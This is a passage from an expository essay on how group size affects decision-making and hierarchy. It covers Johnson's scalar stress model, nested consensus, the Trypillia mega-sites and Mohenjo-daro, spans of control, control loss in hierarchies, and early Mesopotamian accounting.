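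Alberti tested the model on 29 archaeological and ethnographic cases. The most persuasive is Jiangzhai, a Neolithic village in China. Its estimated population was 105 in the early phase, 255 in the middle phase and 71 in the late phase. Its inhabitants built oversized communal buildings only in the middle phase, and these may have helped people meet and settle common business. The case fits a threshold of 127, but it fits any threshold between 105 and 255 equally well.

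The ethnographic cases are less informative. All 20 societies had buildings of this kind, so they cannot show whether smaller communities do without them. Four of the 20 had only 75 to 100 people, well below the supposed threshold. Alberti attributes these exceptions to conservative population estimates.

He also tried to link the Hutterite figures to Johnson's six. Baptized married men vote on a colony's major policies, so he took them as the basal units and estimated their number by dividing each colony's population by the average family size. He reports about 16 men at a split and about 8 afterwards, and considers the lower figure remarkably close to six. But dividing by the family size he states, 8.16, would give about 20 and 10. A new colony would then start well above Johnson's threshold and last until its number of voters had doubled.

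Alberti derived both figures, including the 127, from the Hutterite regression alone and used the other cases only to check it. Later writers have sometimes overstated the evidence for the 127. Dunbar, for example, presents it as a summary of a large amount of ethnographic and archaeological evidence.

### Tests on many societies

Ellyson (2022), in *Applying Gregory Johnson's Concepts of Scalar Stress to Scale and Information Thresholds*, observed that few researchers had applied or extended Johnson's models, and that those few had worked with small case studies. She used Seshat, a databank that describes past societies, from villages to empires, at 100-year intervals, to look for the best predictors of hierarchy in small, medium and large societies. Her method was multiple linear regression, which estimates how strongly each of several variables is associated with an outcome when the others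 stay fixed.

*Information processing tied to emergence of hierarchy in human societies* (2022), a press summary of her study, reports different predictors of hierarchy for each class. In small societies, population and territory predicted hierarchy, as Johnson's theory implies, but so did how developed the government was, including its courts, civic buildings and paid officials. In medium-sized societies, the predictors were population and written texts. In large ones, the population of the capital, the extent of the territory, government and infrastructure mattered more than total population.

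These results support both a link between scale and hierarchy and Johnson's suspicion that total population is not always the best measure of scale. They are weaker evidence about causation. Courts and paid officials are almost part of a hierarchy already, so it isn't surprising that they predict one. Seshat also had no data on disputes or on the number of officials at each level, so Ellyson could test whether larger societies have more hierarchy but not whether disputes and overload led people to create it.

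More recent work has not filled this gap. The Independent Media Institute's *Scale raises the ceiling but fiscal foundations determine whether autocracy or democracy* (2026) describes a study of 40 archaeological cases in which population correlated only weakly with the concentration of power. Larger societies could become more centralized, but many did not. This counts against Johnson if he is read as saying that growth must end in rule by a few, but it doesn't address how often people quarrelled. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, a simulation of early farming, is closer to the subject, but it assumes that larger groups are more likely to split, citing scalar stress as a reason, so its results can't be evidence for that assumption.

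*Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) lists the way coordination gets harder as population grows as a question that still needs formal models. The paper proposes studying it with the tools of computer science, which can compare how much time and communication different ways of organizing a group require. Johnson's pair count makes one such comparison possible, but it assumes that every unit must deal with every other. Many societies grew well beyond his threshold by organizing themselves so that most members didn't have to deal with everyone else.

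## Large groups without permanent rulers

A group can reduce the number of parties to a decision without appointing a ruler. !Kung families may have done this by each reaching agreement internally before the group decided. In Johnson's sequential hierarchy, larger groups can reach consensus the same way by adding more stages.

### Agreeing in stages

A village of 120 adults has 7,140 pairs if every adult is a separate party. The same adults could instead form 60 couples, grouped into 20 extended families of three couples each, and then into four clans of five extended families each.

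| Who has to agree | Meetings | Parties in each | Pairs in each | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two adults in a couple | 60 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| The couples in an extended family | 20 | 3 | 3 | 60 |
| The extended families in a clan | 4 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| The clans in the village | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The village now needs 85 meetings, but none has more than five parties, and meetings at the same stage can happen at the same time. The meetings involve 166 pairs in total, about 2 per cent of 7,140. A person who speaks at every stage deals with ten others instead of 119. A single layer of grouping would reduce the number of pairs much less. If the 60 couples met as equals, they would still form 1,770 pairs, and the 20 extended families would form 190.

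The saving depends on people accepting what their speakers bring back. Johnson expected that talks between extended families would often force each family to reach a new consensus, and that the process would be slow. In the example, starting again from the bottom takes another 85 meetings.

Johnson inferred this arrangement from how !Kung families grouped their huts rather than from watching people make decisions, and he admitted, "I do not know how it works." He suggested that fieldworkers could look for it by checking whether people interact less with more distant kin, but that would be weak evidence because people see less of distant kin for many reasons.

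Nesting also helps less with quarrels than with decisions. In the village of 120 adults, 5,400 of the 7,140 pairs are from different clans, and any of these pairs can still quarrel over a marriage or a share of meat. If disputes arise pair by pair, which the !Kung figures cannot rule out, nesting reduces them only when families and clans restrain their own members.

Johnson's larger examples come from highland New Guinea, where several clans form a political alliance. Across 12 peoples, the largest political units averaged 875 members and 4.2 clans. Mae Enga units had 2,290 people and 6.5 clans, while Maring units had only 200 people but 5.0 clans. Population varied far more than the number of clans, as one would expect if the number of parties were the real constraint. The clan figures are rough because they come from dividing one average population by another. The average clan had 242 members,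 so it must have needed smaller groups inside it to reach consensus.

These alliances did have some leaders, called "big-men", but their influence was usually temporary. The alliances were unstable and warfare was common. Johnson thought they might be close to the largest settled groups that nested consensus can hold together.

### Splitting, ceremonies and walls

When people in a group can't agree, some of them can leave. Johnson considered fission, the splitting of a group, a much more common response to scalar stress than permanent leadership. If the village of 120 adults divides in half, each new village has 1,770 pairs. The other 3,600 pairs are people who now live in different villages and no longer have to agree.

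Fission needs no new organization, but people must have somewhere to go, and the halves lose their integration with each other and the advantages of size. Larger !Kung camps stayed together longer. Yellen attributed this partly to their ability to spare people for hunting, where most trips fail but a success brings in a lot of food.

Archaeologists had often assumed that early villages split in this way but had not documented it. In *Fissioning, Scalar Stress, and Social Evolution in Early Village Societies*, Bandy (2004) concluded that villages in Bolivia's Titicaca Basin split during the Early Formative period and stopped splitting in the Middle Formative, when a religious tradition spread across the region. This timing fits the idea that shared ritual helped larger villages stay together. But evidence from one region cannot easily separate the effect of religion from that of other changes,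 such as a shortage of free land for the people who would have left.

Johnson proposed several ways ritual might reduce the strain. Ceremonial dress shows who belongs to which group, so people don't have to ask. A ceremony with fixed roles leaves fewer things to decide, and a society that exists to stage ceremonies can also settle other business. Ritual can also reduce the number of people who have to coordinate other work. When many !Kung took part in a curing ceremony, fewer people had to coordinate the search for food.

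His best case is central Brazil, where people foraged in small bands for most of the year and gathered to farm in villages of up to 1,400 during the rainy season. These villages had no permanent rulers. Residents belonged to extended families, age groups, men's societies and moieties (the two halves into which a community divides itself). As soon as they finished one ceremony, they began preparing the next. The foraging bands had little of this organization, and ceremonies dwindled in villages that had lost much of their population. This supports a link between ritual and group size, although shrunken villages may also have given up ceremonies because they had too few people to perform them.

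If ritual relieves scalar stress, villages with many small basal units should need more ritual than villages of the same population with fewer, larger units. Johnson found some support for this in Neolithic Europe. Bylany, in what is now the Czech Republic, had an average of 16.7 nuclear families grouped into 7.3 extended families. That grouping reduces the number of pairs of units from about 131 to 23, and villages of Bylany's type have left little trace of ceremony. Many villages in southeastern Europe were of similar size but consisted of separate nuclear families, and they are famous for figurines and other elaborate objects. The contrast fits the prediction, but the two regions differed in many other ways, and a figurine is uncertain evidence of a ceremony. Johnson also warned against reading abundant ritual as a sign of success, since people may hold more ceremonies because their community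 is in trouble.

Buildings can limit contact as well as bring people together. *Energized Crowding and the Generative Role of Settlement Aggregation and Urbanization* (Smith, 2019), a review of research on crowding, describes how early communities enclosed spaces and set aside separate places for different activities. Such walls reduce chance encounters between neighbours. People in the American Southwest also built kivas, ceremonial rooms where residents gathered for group ritual. Smith emphasizes that stress depends on the number of interactions, and so on density as well as population. A spread-out town may therefore be easier to live in than a compact one of the same population, although people who rarely meet may find it harder to decide together.

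### The Trypillia mega-sites

The examples so far contain at most a few thousand people, so the larger Trypillia mega-sites are a harder test of the claim that size compels hierarchy. Farmers built these settlements in Ukraine between about 4200 and 3600 BC. Hofmann, Müller-Scheeßel and Müller (2024), in *Trypillia mega-sites*, estimate that the largest covered 320 hectares and had about 10,000 inhabitants. The density was only about 31 people per hectare, but 10,000 people still form nearly 50 million pairs.

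In theory, nested consensus could work for groups this large. If 10,000 people lived in 2,000 households of five, and no meeting had more than six parties, they would need only five levels of meetings above the household, because each level multiplies the possible population by six. It is much less clear that agreements would hold through five rounds of discussion.

Archaeologists also disagree about how many people were there at once. Hofmann and colleagues argue that farmers lived in the mega-sites all year, growing cereals and pulses and keeping cattle. *The making of chalcolithic assembly places* rejects permanent occupation by tens of thousands of people and proposes that much smaller populations stayed for short periods at sites such as Nebelivka. Some published estimates reach 46,000, so Hofmann and colleagues' 10,000 is moderate. Excavators of Nebelivka have considered seasonal assembly,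 pilgrimage and permanent residence under shared government. If people came for only part of the year, they could avoid many disputes by going home, and the site would resemble a much larger version of the Brazilian villages.

Hofmann and colleagues looked for signs of an elite by measuring the floor areas of about 7,000 houses at 38 Trypillia settlements. They summarized the differences with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all houses are the same size and approaches 1 when one household has nearly all the space. The overall coefficient was 0.24, and it was not significantly higher in larger settlements than in smaller ones. As people gathered into large settlements between about 4200 and 3800 BC, the coefficient fell from roughly 0.25 to 0.20. It then rose to as much as 0.25 in the last phase of the mega-sites and exceeded 0.30 at some of the smaller settlements that followed.

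Hofmann and colleagues conclude that residents of the mega-sites had effective ways of limiting inequality. The standard house plans and ring-shaped layouts, which gave households equal access to central open spaces, fit this conclusion. The researchers also consider the return of inequality a decisive factor in the sites' decline, but this is less certain because the highest inequality coefficients date from after people had begun to disperse. Inequality may have driven people away, or the move to smaller settlements may have allowed it to grow.

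None of this shows directly who made decisions. The especially large houses around some settlements' central spaces could have belonged to leading families. The calculations also leave out communal buildings, which stood in prominent places and may have served as meeting halls. Nebelivka had such assembly houses but Talianki, another mega-site, apparently did not, so residents of different sites may have governed themselves differently. There is good evidence that the mega-sites had no conspicuous ruling class, but much weaker evidence that they had no rulers at all.

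### Mohenjo-daro and the other Indus cities

There is less doubt that the cities of the Indus civilization, in what are now Pakistan and northwestern India, had permanent populations. The Past's *Mohenjo-daro* puts that city's peak population at an estimated 40,000. Under the same assumptions, that many people would need six levels of meetings, only one more than a mega-site.

Mohenjo-daro had planned streets, drains and standardized bricks, but excavators have found no palaces, royal tombs or statues of rulers. For most of the past century, many archaeologists assumed that the city had rulers and that evidence of them would turn up. *Did this ancient society thrive without elites?* (Chapman, 2026) quotes Adam Green, an archaeologist at the University of York, as saying "Kings are not subtle." He thinks a hundred years of digging is long enough to have found evidence of them.

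Green also cites positive evidence, including the carved seals that people used to protect and trade goods. Excavators have found these seals in many homes at Mohenjo-daro, while in Mesopotamia they are more often concentrated in temples and palaces. Green interprets some buildings at prominent intersections as public places where people met and negotiated, because they had entrances on several sides and lacked the hearths and courtyards of houses.

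House sizes at Mohenjo-daro, like those at the Trypillia sites, suggest limited inequality. The Gini coefficient for the whole city is 0.44, whereas Chapman reports 0.71 for Ur and 0.67 for Ugarit, two cities in West Asia. In one neighbourhood where Green and his colleagues could order the houses by age, the coefficient fell from 0.39 to 0.23 over about four centuries. The Independent Media Institute's *Building Fairer Cities* (2026) lists several possible reasons, including equal access to land and fuel for bricks or a limit on house size, but says nobody knows which is right. Houses in one neighbourhood tend to be more alike than houses across a city, so the 0.23 should not be compared with the 0.71 for Ur.

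The most serious objection comes from Massimo Vidale of the University of Padua, who told Chapman that archaeologists have excavated only elite neighbourhoods and that ordinary people lived in suburbs now under eight metres of silt. If he is right, the house sizes show equality only among the rich. New excavations could settle this. For now, his objection seriously weakens the case for an egalitarian city, though it doesn't explain why the elite neighbourhoods have no palace. Several wealthy families may have ruled Mohenjo-daro together, without a king.

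Danika Parikh of the University of Sussex adds that skeletons from Harappa, another Indus city, show signs of violence and differences in health that may indicate greater inequality there. So Mohenjo-daro may not be typical.

The drains and streets do not show whether Mohenjo-daro had a central authority either. Gary Feinman, an archaeologist who has worked with Green, flatly denies that such projects need one. Some order arises without anyone planning it. Kohler and colleagues give the example of foragers' footpaths, which gradually become more efficient through repeated use. A drain shared by many houses takes more deliberate coordination, since it must run downhill past all of them. Common standards could have reduced the need to coordinate. The city's builders made bricks in a fixed ratio of 4:2:1, so those working on adjoining walls did not have to agree on the proportions. But we cannot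 tell from the bricks whether the standard came from custom, a council or an official.

### Does scale dictate political form?

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow used both cases in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) to argue that scale does not determine political form. Rad Geek's *Cities Without States and Social Scale Without Social Control* reproduces a passage describing the view they oppose, that foraging bands could be egalitarian because they were tiny and larger societies could not. Graeber and Wengrow object that foragers already belonged to clans and other groups that spanned great distances, so living among strangers was not new when cities appeared. If people could organize themselves in several ways at the same scale, choosing among those ways was a political decision.

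*Material conditions and human freedom* (Rossi, de Dijn and colleagues, 2024) describes the claim that complexity need not imply hierarchy as one of the most debated in *The Dawn of Everything*. In *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), the historian Walter Scheidel welcomed the book's doubts about the link between state power and civilization, but criticized it for giving too much weight to ideas and for failing to explain the broad course of human development. The archaeologist Michael Smith was harsher in *Early Cities in The Dawn of Everything: Shoddy Scholarship in Support of Pedestrian Conclusions* (2022). In his 2019 chapter on crowding, Smith had himself criticized archaeologists for assuming that early cities all had despots, so he was not defending that idea.

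Scheidel's objection about the broad course of history seems right, but it is compatible with much of Graeber and Wengrow's claim. One well-documented city without rulers would refute the claim that size always compels permanent rule, but it would not explain why most of the largest polities of the past 5,000 years have had kings, officials and armies. Size could make permanent rulers much more likely without making them inevitable, and a handful of exceptions is little help in estimating how much more likely.

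A convincing exception would need thousands of people who lived together for much of the year and made important decisions together. Ten thousand people in self-governing neighbourhoods form a large settlement, but not necessarily a large integrated group. The exception would also have to lack a minority that permanently directed everyone else, which is a stricter condition than having no king. House sizes are limited evidence of who held power, because an official can live in an ordinary house and a rich family may have no authority.

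Nested councils complicate the test further because they are a kind of hierarchy. A mega-site whose residents made decisions through household, neighbourhood and town meetings would fit Johnson's theory, which allows for either nested consensus or a standing chain of command. It would count only against the narrower claim that large groups need permanent rulers, and against his suggestion that the New Guinea alliances, with 2,400 people at most, may be near the limit for settled groups. Only a case of thousands of people regularly deciding together, with no smaller groups in between, would show that large groups can do without levels. Nothing found at the Trypillia or Indus sites suggests that people there made decisions this way.

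A council can also be hard to distinguish from a government. In the village of 120 adults, four people speak for the clans at the last meeting. The village decides by nested consensus if each clan picks a new speaker every time and can reject the result. If the same four people speak year after year and their agreement binds everyone, they have become rulers. Both versions of the village have the same number of meetings and the same pair count, and their meeting houses would probably leave the same remains.

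## What a chain of command saves and what it loses

If the same four speakers decide for the village year after year, they form the top of what Johnson calls a simultaneous hierarchy, a standing chain of command in which a minority directs the rest at several levels at once. Unlike the upper levels of nested consensus, this chain stays in place between meetings, so its members can act on an order without waiting for everyone to agree.

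### Counting the links

Everyone in a chain of command except the person at the top reports to one superior. A group of n members therefore has only n − 1 links, although it has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of members. For 1,000 members, that is 999 links and 499,500 pairs. A newcomer adds only one link, however large the group is. If each superior has six subordinates, nobody has to deal with more than seven people.

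Counting links overstates the saving, because someone still has to make different people's work fit together. In Johnson's 1978 model for Redman and colleagues, 20 information sources need 380 units of work without a coordinator. A coordinator has 20 channels to monitor but must still reconcile all 190 pairs of activities and deal with each source, so the total falls only to 230.

A second coordinator reduces it to 132. Each coordinator reconciles the 45 pairs among ten sources, and a single link between the coordinators replaces the 100 pairs that have one source on each side. The model assumes that integration stays constant, which is doubtful here. Two coordinators can hardly settle everything that 100 pairs would have worked out, so some of the hierarchy's savings probably come from coordinating less.

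Johnson expected rulers to resist dividing the top office because it would mean sharing power. He therefore thought that states whose centre directly controlled many more than six or seven units would be under strain. The Ashanti state in West Africa had more than nine units and faced attempts at secession, while the Yoruba state had six and relatively little internal dissension. The contrast fits his model, but he chose only a few cases, and states can face revolts for many other reasons.

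Adding levels lets a hierarchy grow without giving anyone more subordinates. Johnson gives the population it could integrate as roughly

population = S × C^L

where S is the size of a basal unit, C is the average number of units under one superior, and L is the number of levels of control. The table assumes basal units of 150 people and six units under each superior.

| Levels of control | Basal units | Officials | People |
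|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 900 |
| 2 | 36 | 7 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 216 | 43 | 32,400 |
| 6 | 46,656 | 9,331 | about 7 million |
| 9 | about 10 million | about 2 million | about 1.5 billion |

Each new level multiplies the possible population by six, and Johnson thought this helped explain why many early states expanded so fast. The formula gives only the number of people a hierarchy has room for. It doesn't show that orders from the top would reach them or that they would obey.

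### Officials per thousand people

In the table, the number of officials grows roughly in proportion to the population, with 1.1 per 1,000 people at one level and 1.3 at six. Johnson believed that larger societies need fewer officials per person. He divided the number of types of political official in each of Ember's 23 societies by its population and found a correlation of −0.96 between this ratio and population. He inferred that basal units must become larger as societies grow, for example from families to clans.

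Much of this correlation arises because dividing any number by population tends to give a smaller result in larger societies. If the number of types varied as much as it does in Ember's data but were unrelated to population, the correlation would still be about −0.94.

The number of types of official is also a poor proxy for the number of officials. A polity of seven million with six levels could have 9,331 officials but only six types, one for each level. It would have about 1,300 times fewer types per 1,000 people than a chiefdom of 900, even though the basal units in both have 150 people. Ember's data therefore do not show that basal units grow. Johnson had better support in the sociologist Peter Blau's research on modern organizations, which found that as an organization grows, its units get larger and administrators make up a smaller share of its staff.

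### How many subordinates one superior can direct

The number of subordinates or units that report directly to one superior is the span of control. Johnson collected figures from very different organizations:

| Organizations | Average span | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of 52 organizations around Birmingham, England | 6.08 | 2–14 |
| 53 state and territorial employment agencies in the United States | 6.6 | 2–13 |
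| Eight subchiefs in Basutoland (now Lesotho), 1938 | 5.13 | 2–11 |
| Prefectures of late imperial China | 5 to 6 | 1–24 |

The averages are close, even though the Birmingham organizations alone had between 251 and 16,500 employees and did work as different as making chocolate bars and repairing roads. But six is only typical, and with a standard deviation of about three among the Birmingham spans, spans of three or nine were not unusual. The averages also show only what organizations did, not necessarily what worked best.

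In 1969, Carzo and Yanouzas experimentally compared the performance of two designs for a 15-member organization. In one, a single executive directed the other 14 members. The other had four levels, and each superior had two subordinates. The four-level design performed significantly better. This is evidence against a span of 14, but it cannot show whether a span of six is better than two or four.

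Other estimates are lower. The sociologist Stanley Udy, whom Johnson cites in his chapter for Redman and colleagues, concluded from studies of work in nonindustrial societies that one administrator can coordinate about four activities. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* (2019) cites a preferred ratio between 3 and 4 from one level to the next in many human and animal hierarchies. With a span of four, six levels would hold only about 614,000 people instead of seven million. Two more levels would make up the difference, so a polity can grow large with narrow spans if it can sustain a longer chain.

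Spans in China varied widely because officials' duties differed by region. Spans were wide in the core regions, where formal administrators did little except collect taxes, and people outside the formal administration handled most other public business. They were narrow on the periphery, where officials also had to keep order in places at risk of military trouble. Johnson notes that researchers have found the same pattern in other organizations, with spans narrowing as duties become more complex or varied.

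Simple duties take less of a superior's time. Suppose an official can spend 40 hours a week on subordinates. If each subordinate handles only taxes and needs two hours, the official can direct 20. If each also handles lawsuits and garrisons and needs eight hours, the official can direct only five. Simple duties may also need less coordination between subordinates. One district can usually collect its taxes whatever the next district does, but two districts facing the same rebels have to coordinate their troops.

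### Control loss

An order can also change at each additional level. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that this limits how large a firm can profitably grow. As van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) explain in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, he defined control as α, the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. The remainder, 1 − α, is control loss, which includes distortion of both orders on the way down and reports on the way up. Williamson expected some loss even when subordinates fully share their superiors' goals, and more when they don't.

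He assumed that the losses multiply. If every handover preserves the same fraction α of the intention it receives, then α^k of the original survives k handovers. With α at 0.9, 81 per cent survives two handovers and 53 per cent survives six. The seven million people in the table are six handovers from the ruler, counting the last one to the basal units, so little more than half of what the ruler intends would happen. The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. Six handovers would preserve 74 per cent of the intention if α were 0.95, but only 26 per cent if it were 0.8.

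Williamson's evidence that messages deteriorate came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and arguments along a chain by word of mouth. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and participants often believed they had left out nothing important. When eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous person's sketch, the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Almost all later experiments have confirmed that longer chains introduce more errors.

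But messages are harder to preserve in these chains than in most administrations. Someone who copies a sketch cannot compare it with the original, while an official can query an order that makes no sense, and a ruler can send an inspector to the villages. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn accept that managers can open channels that bypass intermediate levels, but argue that some loss will always remain. Written orders and records may also reduce the loss, and Johnson wondered whether some writing systems developed partly for this reason.

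In Williamson's model, control loss limits a firm because costs grow faster than useful output. With a span of six and α at 0.9, a new level multiplies the number of production workers by 6 but their useful output by only 5.4. After six handovers, 46,656 workers produce as much as about 24,800 would if every intention were carried out in full. Each new level raises the number of workers needed for a given output by about 11 per cent, and eventually another level costs more than it earns.

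A firm could shorten the chain by widening its spans. A span of 36 would connect the top to 46,656 workers in three handovers instead of six. But each superior would have much less time for each subordinate, and more misunderstandings might go unnoticed. The shorter chain preserves more of an intention only if each handover preserves more than 81 per cent, because three handovers at 81 per cent preserve as much as six at 90 per cent.

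The economists Calvo and Wellisz objected in 1978 that supervision can remove the limit. If employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work, they have a reason to work properly all the time, however long the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result, arguing that it depends on special assumptions, and cite a later mathematical refutation. Even if the result holds, surprise checks deal mainly with shirking and don't help an employee who is working hard on an order that someone higher up misunderstood.

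Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and conjecture that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a superior with poor information gives poor orders and asks the wrong questions, which makes the information worse still. Control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of ten runs, and later in the other two. Control did not collapse in an earlier version, in which the quality of answers was proportional to the quality of the questions. The collapse appeared after they made answers worsen faster than questions. They had experimental reasons for the change, but the word "inevitability" in their title is too strong for a result that depends on that change.

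### Delay and detours

Even a message that arrives intact takes time. Economists, among them Roy Radner in *The organization of decentralized information processing* (1993), have studied organizations as ways of dividing the work of handling information. If a ruler wants the total harvest of 46,656 communities and a clerk can add one figure a minute, a single clerk would need more than 32 days without a break. In a hierarchy with a span of six, officials at the same level can work at the same time, so each of the six levels takes six minutes and the whole count takes 36.

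A span of 36 would reduce the number of levels to three, but each official would need 36 minutes, or 108 minutes in all. The narrow span is faster as long as adding takes most of the time. If each report also has to travel for a day, the count takes a little over six days with six levels and a little over three with three. Tall hierarchies are therefore better suited to heavy calculation, and flat ones to slow communication. (The same arithmetic applies to AI agents arranged in a tree, with seconds in place of days.)

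Patacconi (2009), in *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, also accounts for the work superiors do to stop subordinates from duplicating one another's efforts. Under fairly simple conditions, superiors nearer the top spend more time on this coordination and have fewer subordinates. When specialization brings large gains, greater urgency tends to widen spans and flatten the hierarchy. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* also concludes that spans should widen toward the bottom, but less so when saving time matters more than saving wages. It cites evidence that spans do widen this way in businesses and are more uniform in armies, where cost is secondary.

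A tree also has only one route between any two members. If two neighbouring villages belong to different main branches of the six-level polity, a message between them takes twelve handovers, although the villagers could walk across and talk. Losing one official just below the ruler would cut off a sixth of the population. Real administrations add cross-links to avoid such problems, but each link reduces the saving.

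### Why people accept a chain of command

A hierarchy might be useful to a large group because of these savings, but they don't explain why anyone would agree to be at the bottom of it.

Faster decisions could be one reason. Perret, Hart and Powers (2020), in *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, simulated groups of up to 1,000 members, each with an opinion between 0 and 1 and an influence score. At each step, one member speaks to 30 others, and each listener moves toward the speaker's opinion:

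new opinion = old opinion + (speaker's influence − listener's influence) × (speaker's opinion − old opinion)

Leaders have an influence of 0.75 and followers 0.25, so a follower who listens to a leader moves half the distance between their opinions. A leader is 81 times as likely to speak as any one follower. When the speaker has no more influence than the listener, the model sets the difference in influence to 0.01, so the listener moves 1 per cent of the way. The discussion ends when the standard deviation of opinions falls below 0.05.

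Groups with a few leaders agreed sooner than groups without any, and their decision time rose less steeply with size. The leaders did not need to know more than anyone else. With several leaders, the outcome was less predictable because they could draw followers toward opposite opinions and were slow to persuade one another.

This clearly shows how leaders could save time, but part of the advantage comes from the 1 per cent rule. Members of a leaderless group all have equal influence, so they barely change one another's opinions and agree slowly. Equals who listened to one another more readily would settle sooner. Perret and colleagues found that the advantage held for different influence scores. The model also measures only how quickly a group agrees, not how good its decision is.

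They then let offspring inherit their parents' influence. Long discussions reduced a group's resources, and influential members could direct a larger share of those resources to themselves. The time saved in discussion was sometimes enough for a few leaders and many followers to evolve despite this inequality. *Playing the political game* (2023) reports a similar result for groups that negotiate their own rules. It cites Mesa Verde in the southwestern United States, where evidence of hierarchy increases with the size of settlements. That fits the explanation, but larger settlements may also have had more surplus for a ruler to take.

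Influence may become concentrated even when a group is not trying to save time. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) measured how strong people's prestige psychology is, roughly their readiness to follow those whom others already look up to. In the study's simulations, a tendency that strong was enough for a few people to lead a group's decisions without coercion. *Being a leader or being the leader* (2019) distinguishes this informal hierarchy from institutional hierarchy, in which the group creates rules about who leads and enforces them by monitoring and punishment. Institutional hierarchy takes more work to maintain, so the appeal of prestigious people cannot fully explain it.

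The main alternative is that some people forced others to obey and took the surplus. Conflict may increase with group size even without any limit on communication. In the simulations in *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* (2022), aggressive strategies become more common as groups grow. But it is hard to explain how domination could begin, because foragers often join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them, and a would-be ruler cannot pay soldiers before there is a surplus to take.

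*An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership* (Powers and Lehmann, 2014) combines the two explanations. In one version of the model, a leaderless group of n people produces a surplus with probability e^(−0.1n), and a group with a leader does so with probability e^(−0.01n). For 20 people, the probabilities are 14 per cent and 82 per cent. People therefore do better under a leader even if the leader keeps part of the surplus. The extra resources allow the group to grow to as many as 80 people, compared with about 40 without a leader. These larger groups then crowd out leaderless people nearby, which makes it difficult to return to living without leaders.

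After that, followers can restrain a leader mainly by leaving. When leaving does them no harm, leaders have to share most of the surplus. When one in five of those who leave dies, followers put up with leaders who keep more of it. Leadership that people first accepted for its benefits becomes despotic, even if leaders start without an army.

Powers and Lehmann assume in their model that leadership is beneficial. When they made leaderless groups almost as good at producing a surplus, hierarchy did not spread. They show how a useful leader could become a despot, which neither the benefits of leadership nor coercion explains well alone. *Energy, hierarchy and the origin of inequality* (2019) takes the same view more speculatively, arguing that it is hard to explain why hierarchy emerged unless it brought some advantage, or why it became so unequal unless coercion was involved.

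Historical evidence supports the part about leaving. Early states formed in the narrow valleys of Peru, where farmers had few places to go, and much less readily in the Amazon basin, where land was plentiful. In Egypt, deserts on both sides of the Nile made it hard to escape the pharaohs' taxes. But people who cannot leave are also easier to conquer, so these cases fit a history of domination just as well. They are better evidence for how rulers could take so much than for why people first accepted rulers.

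## How tokens, writing and knotted cords were used to keep records

A ruler with a long chain of command depends on reports that many people have passed along. In 414 BC Nicias, an Athenian general losing a war in Sicily, sent his report home as a letter because he feared messengers would garble it. Kohler and colleagues cite this episode, recorded by the historian Thucydides, to show how writing avoids the errors that build up when people relay a message by word of mouth.

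A written record can travel without its author. It also outlasts memory, so a clerk can look up in spring what a farmer borrowed in autumn, and someone else can check the record against the grain in the store. This lets strangers hold one another to account. Two neighbours can settle a small debt from memory, with other villagers as witnesses, but a clerk who has never met a foreman has to work differently and can check the foreman's claims against a document that someone else has sealed.

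Records are also expensive. Kohler and colleagues point out that a society that relies on them eventually needs scribes, schools, libraries and archives.

### From clay tokens to written accounts

The best-documented development of record-keeping took place in Mesopotamia. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat dates its beginning to around 8500 BC, with small clay tokens in plain shapes. Englund, in *Accounting in Proto-Cuneiform*, thinks she read too much into the variety of shapes but agrees that some of the simple ones were the precursors of writing.

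Shortly before 3300 BC, people began to enclose sets of tokens in clay balls and roll carved cylinder seals over the surface. The seal could show who vouched for the contents. Nobody could add or remove a token without breaking the ball, but checking the contents also meant breaking it. On some balls, people also pressed the tokens into the outside, leaving marks that anyone could count, so the tokens inside were hardly necessary. Numerical tablets were solid pieces of clay with the same kinds of marks and no tokens. Scribes then added one or two signs for goods such as butter oil, textiles or sheep.

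Proto-cuneiform, the earliest Mesopotamian writing, appeared around 3300 BC. About 85 per cent of the surviving texts are administrative, and most of the rest are lists of words. The known tablets from the earlier of the script's two phases all come from the city of Uruk, and fewer than 1 per cent of them are word lists, compared with nearly 20 per cent in the later phase. What survives suggests that the first scribes wrote almost nothing except accounts, though people may have written other things on materials that have since decayed.

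These accounts already had two levels. Small tablets, up to about eight centimetres square, recorded single receipts or transfers, and larger, rarer ones combined many such entries. Reading the tablets took training, because the value of a number sign depended on what it counted. The same small round impression could stand for ten jars of butter oil, about 150 litres of barley or a field of about six hectares.

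Administrators also used an artificial year of twelve thirty-day months. The sign for a daily ration corresponded to one-thirtieth of the basic unit of grain, so Englund infers that the basic unit was one labourer's monthly ration. If so, an official could plan without counting days or bowls. Twenty labourers working for five months would need 100 units.

### A foreman's account from Umma

More than a thousand years later, scribes of the Ur III state, which ruled southern Mesopotamia from 2112 to 2004 BC, used the same methods to supervise labour in great detail. Englund (2003), in *The Year*, reconstructs one complete account from the city of Umma, dating from about 2036 BC. It covers a foreman named Lu-Šara and the 33 men he directed for the temple household of the god Šara.

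The scribe measured everything in workdays. A workday was the labour expected of one man in one day. Twenty-four of the men owed half the normal amount, so together they owed 24 × ½ × 12 months × 30 days, or 4,320 workdays. The other nine were porters, who owed the full amount. Eight served all year and one served four months, which made 8⅓ × 12 × 30, or 3,000 workdays. The table gives the whole account, rounded to full days.

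| Entry | Workdays | Problem of supervision it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit from the previous year | 456 | A foreman could otherwise escape old debts when a new year began |
| Expected work of the 24 half-norm men | 4,320 | Superiors need to know how much work to demand for the men they assigned |
| Expected work of the nine porters | 3,000 | The same |
| Apprentices' work for a provincial tax | 420 | Each foreman must contribute a share |
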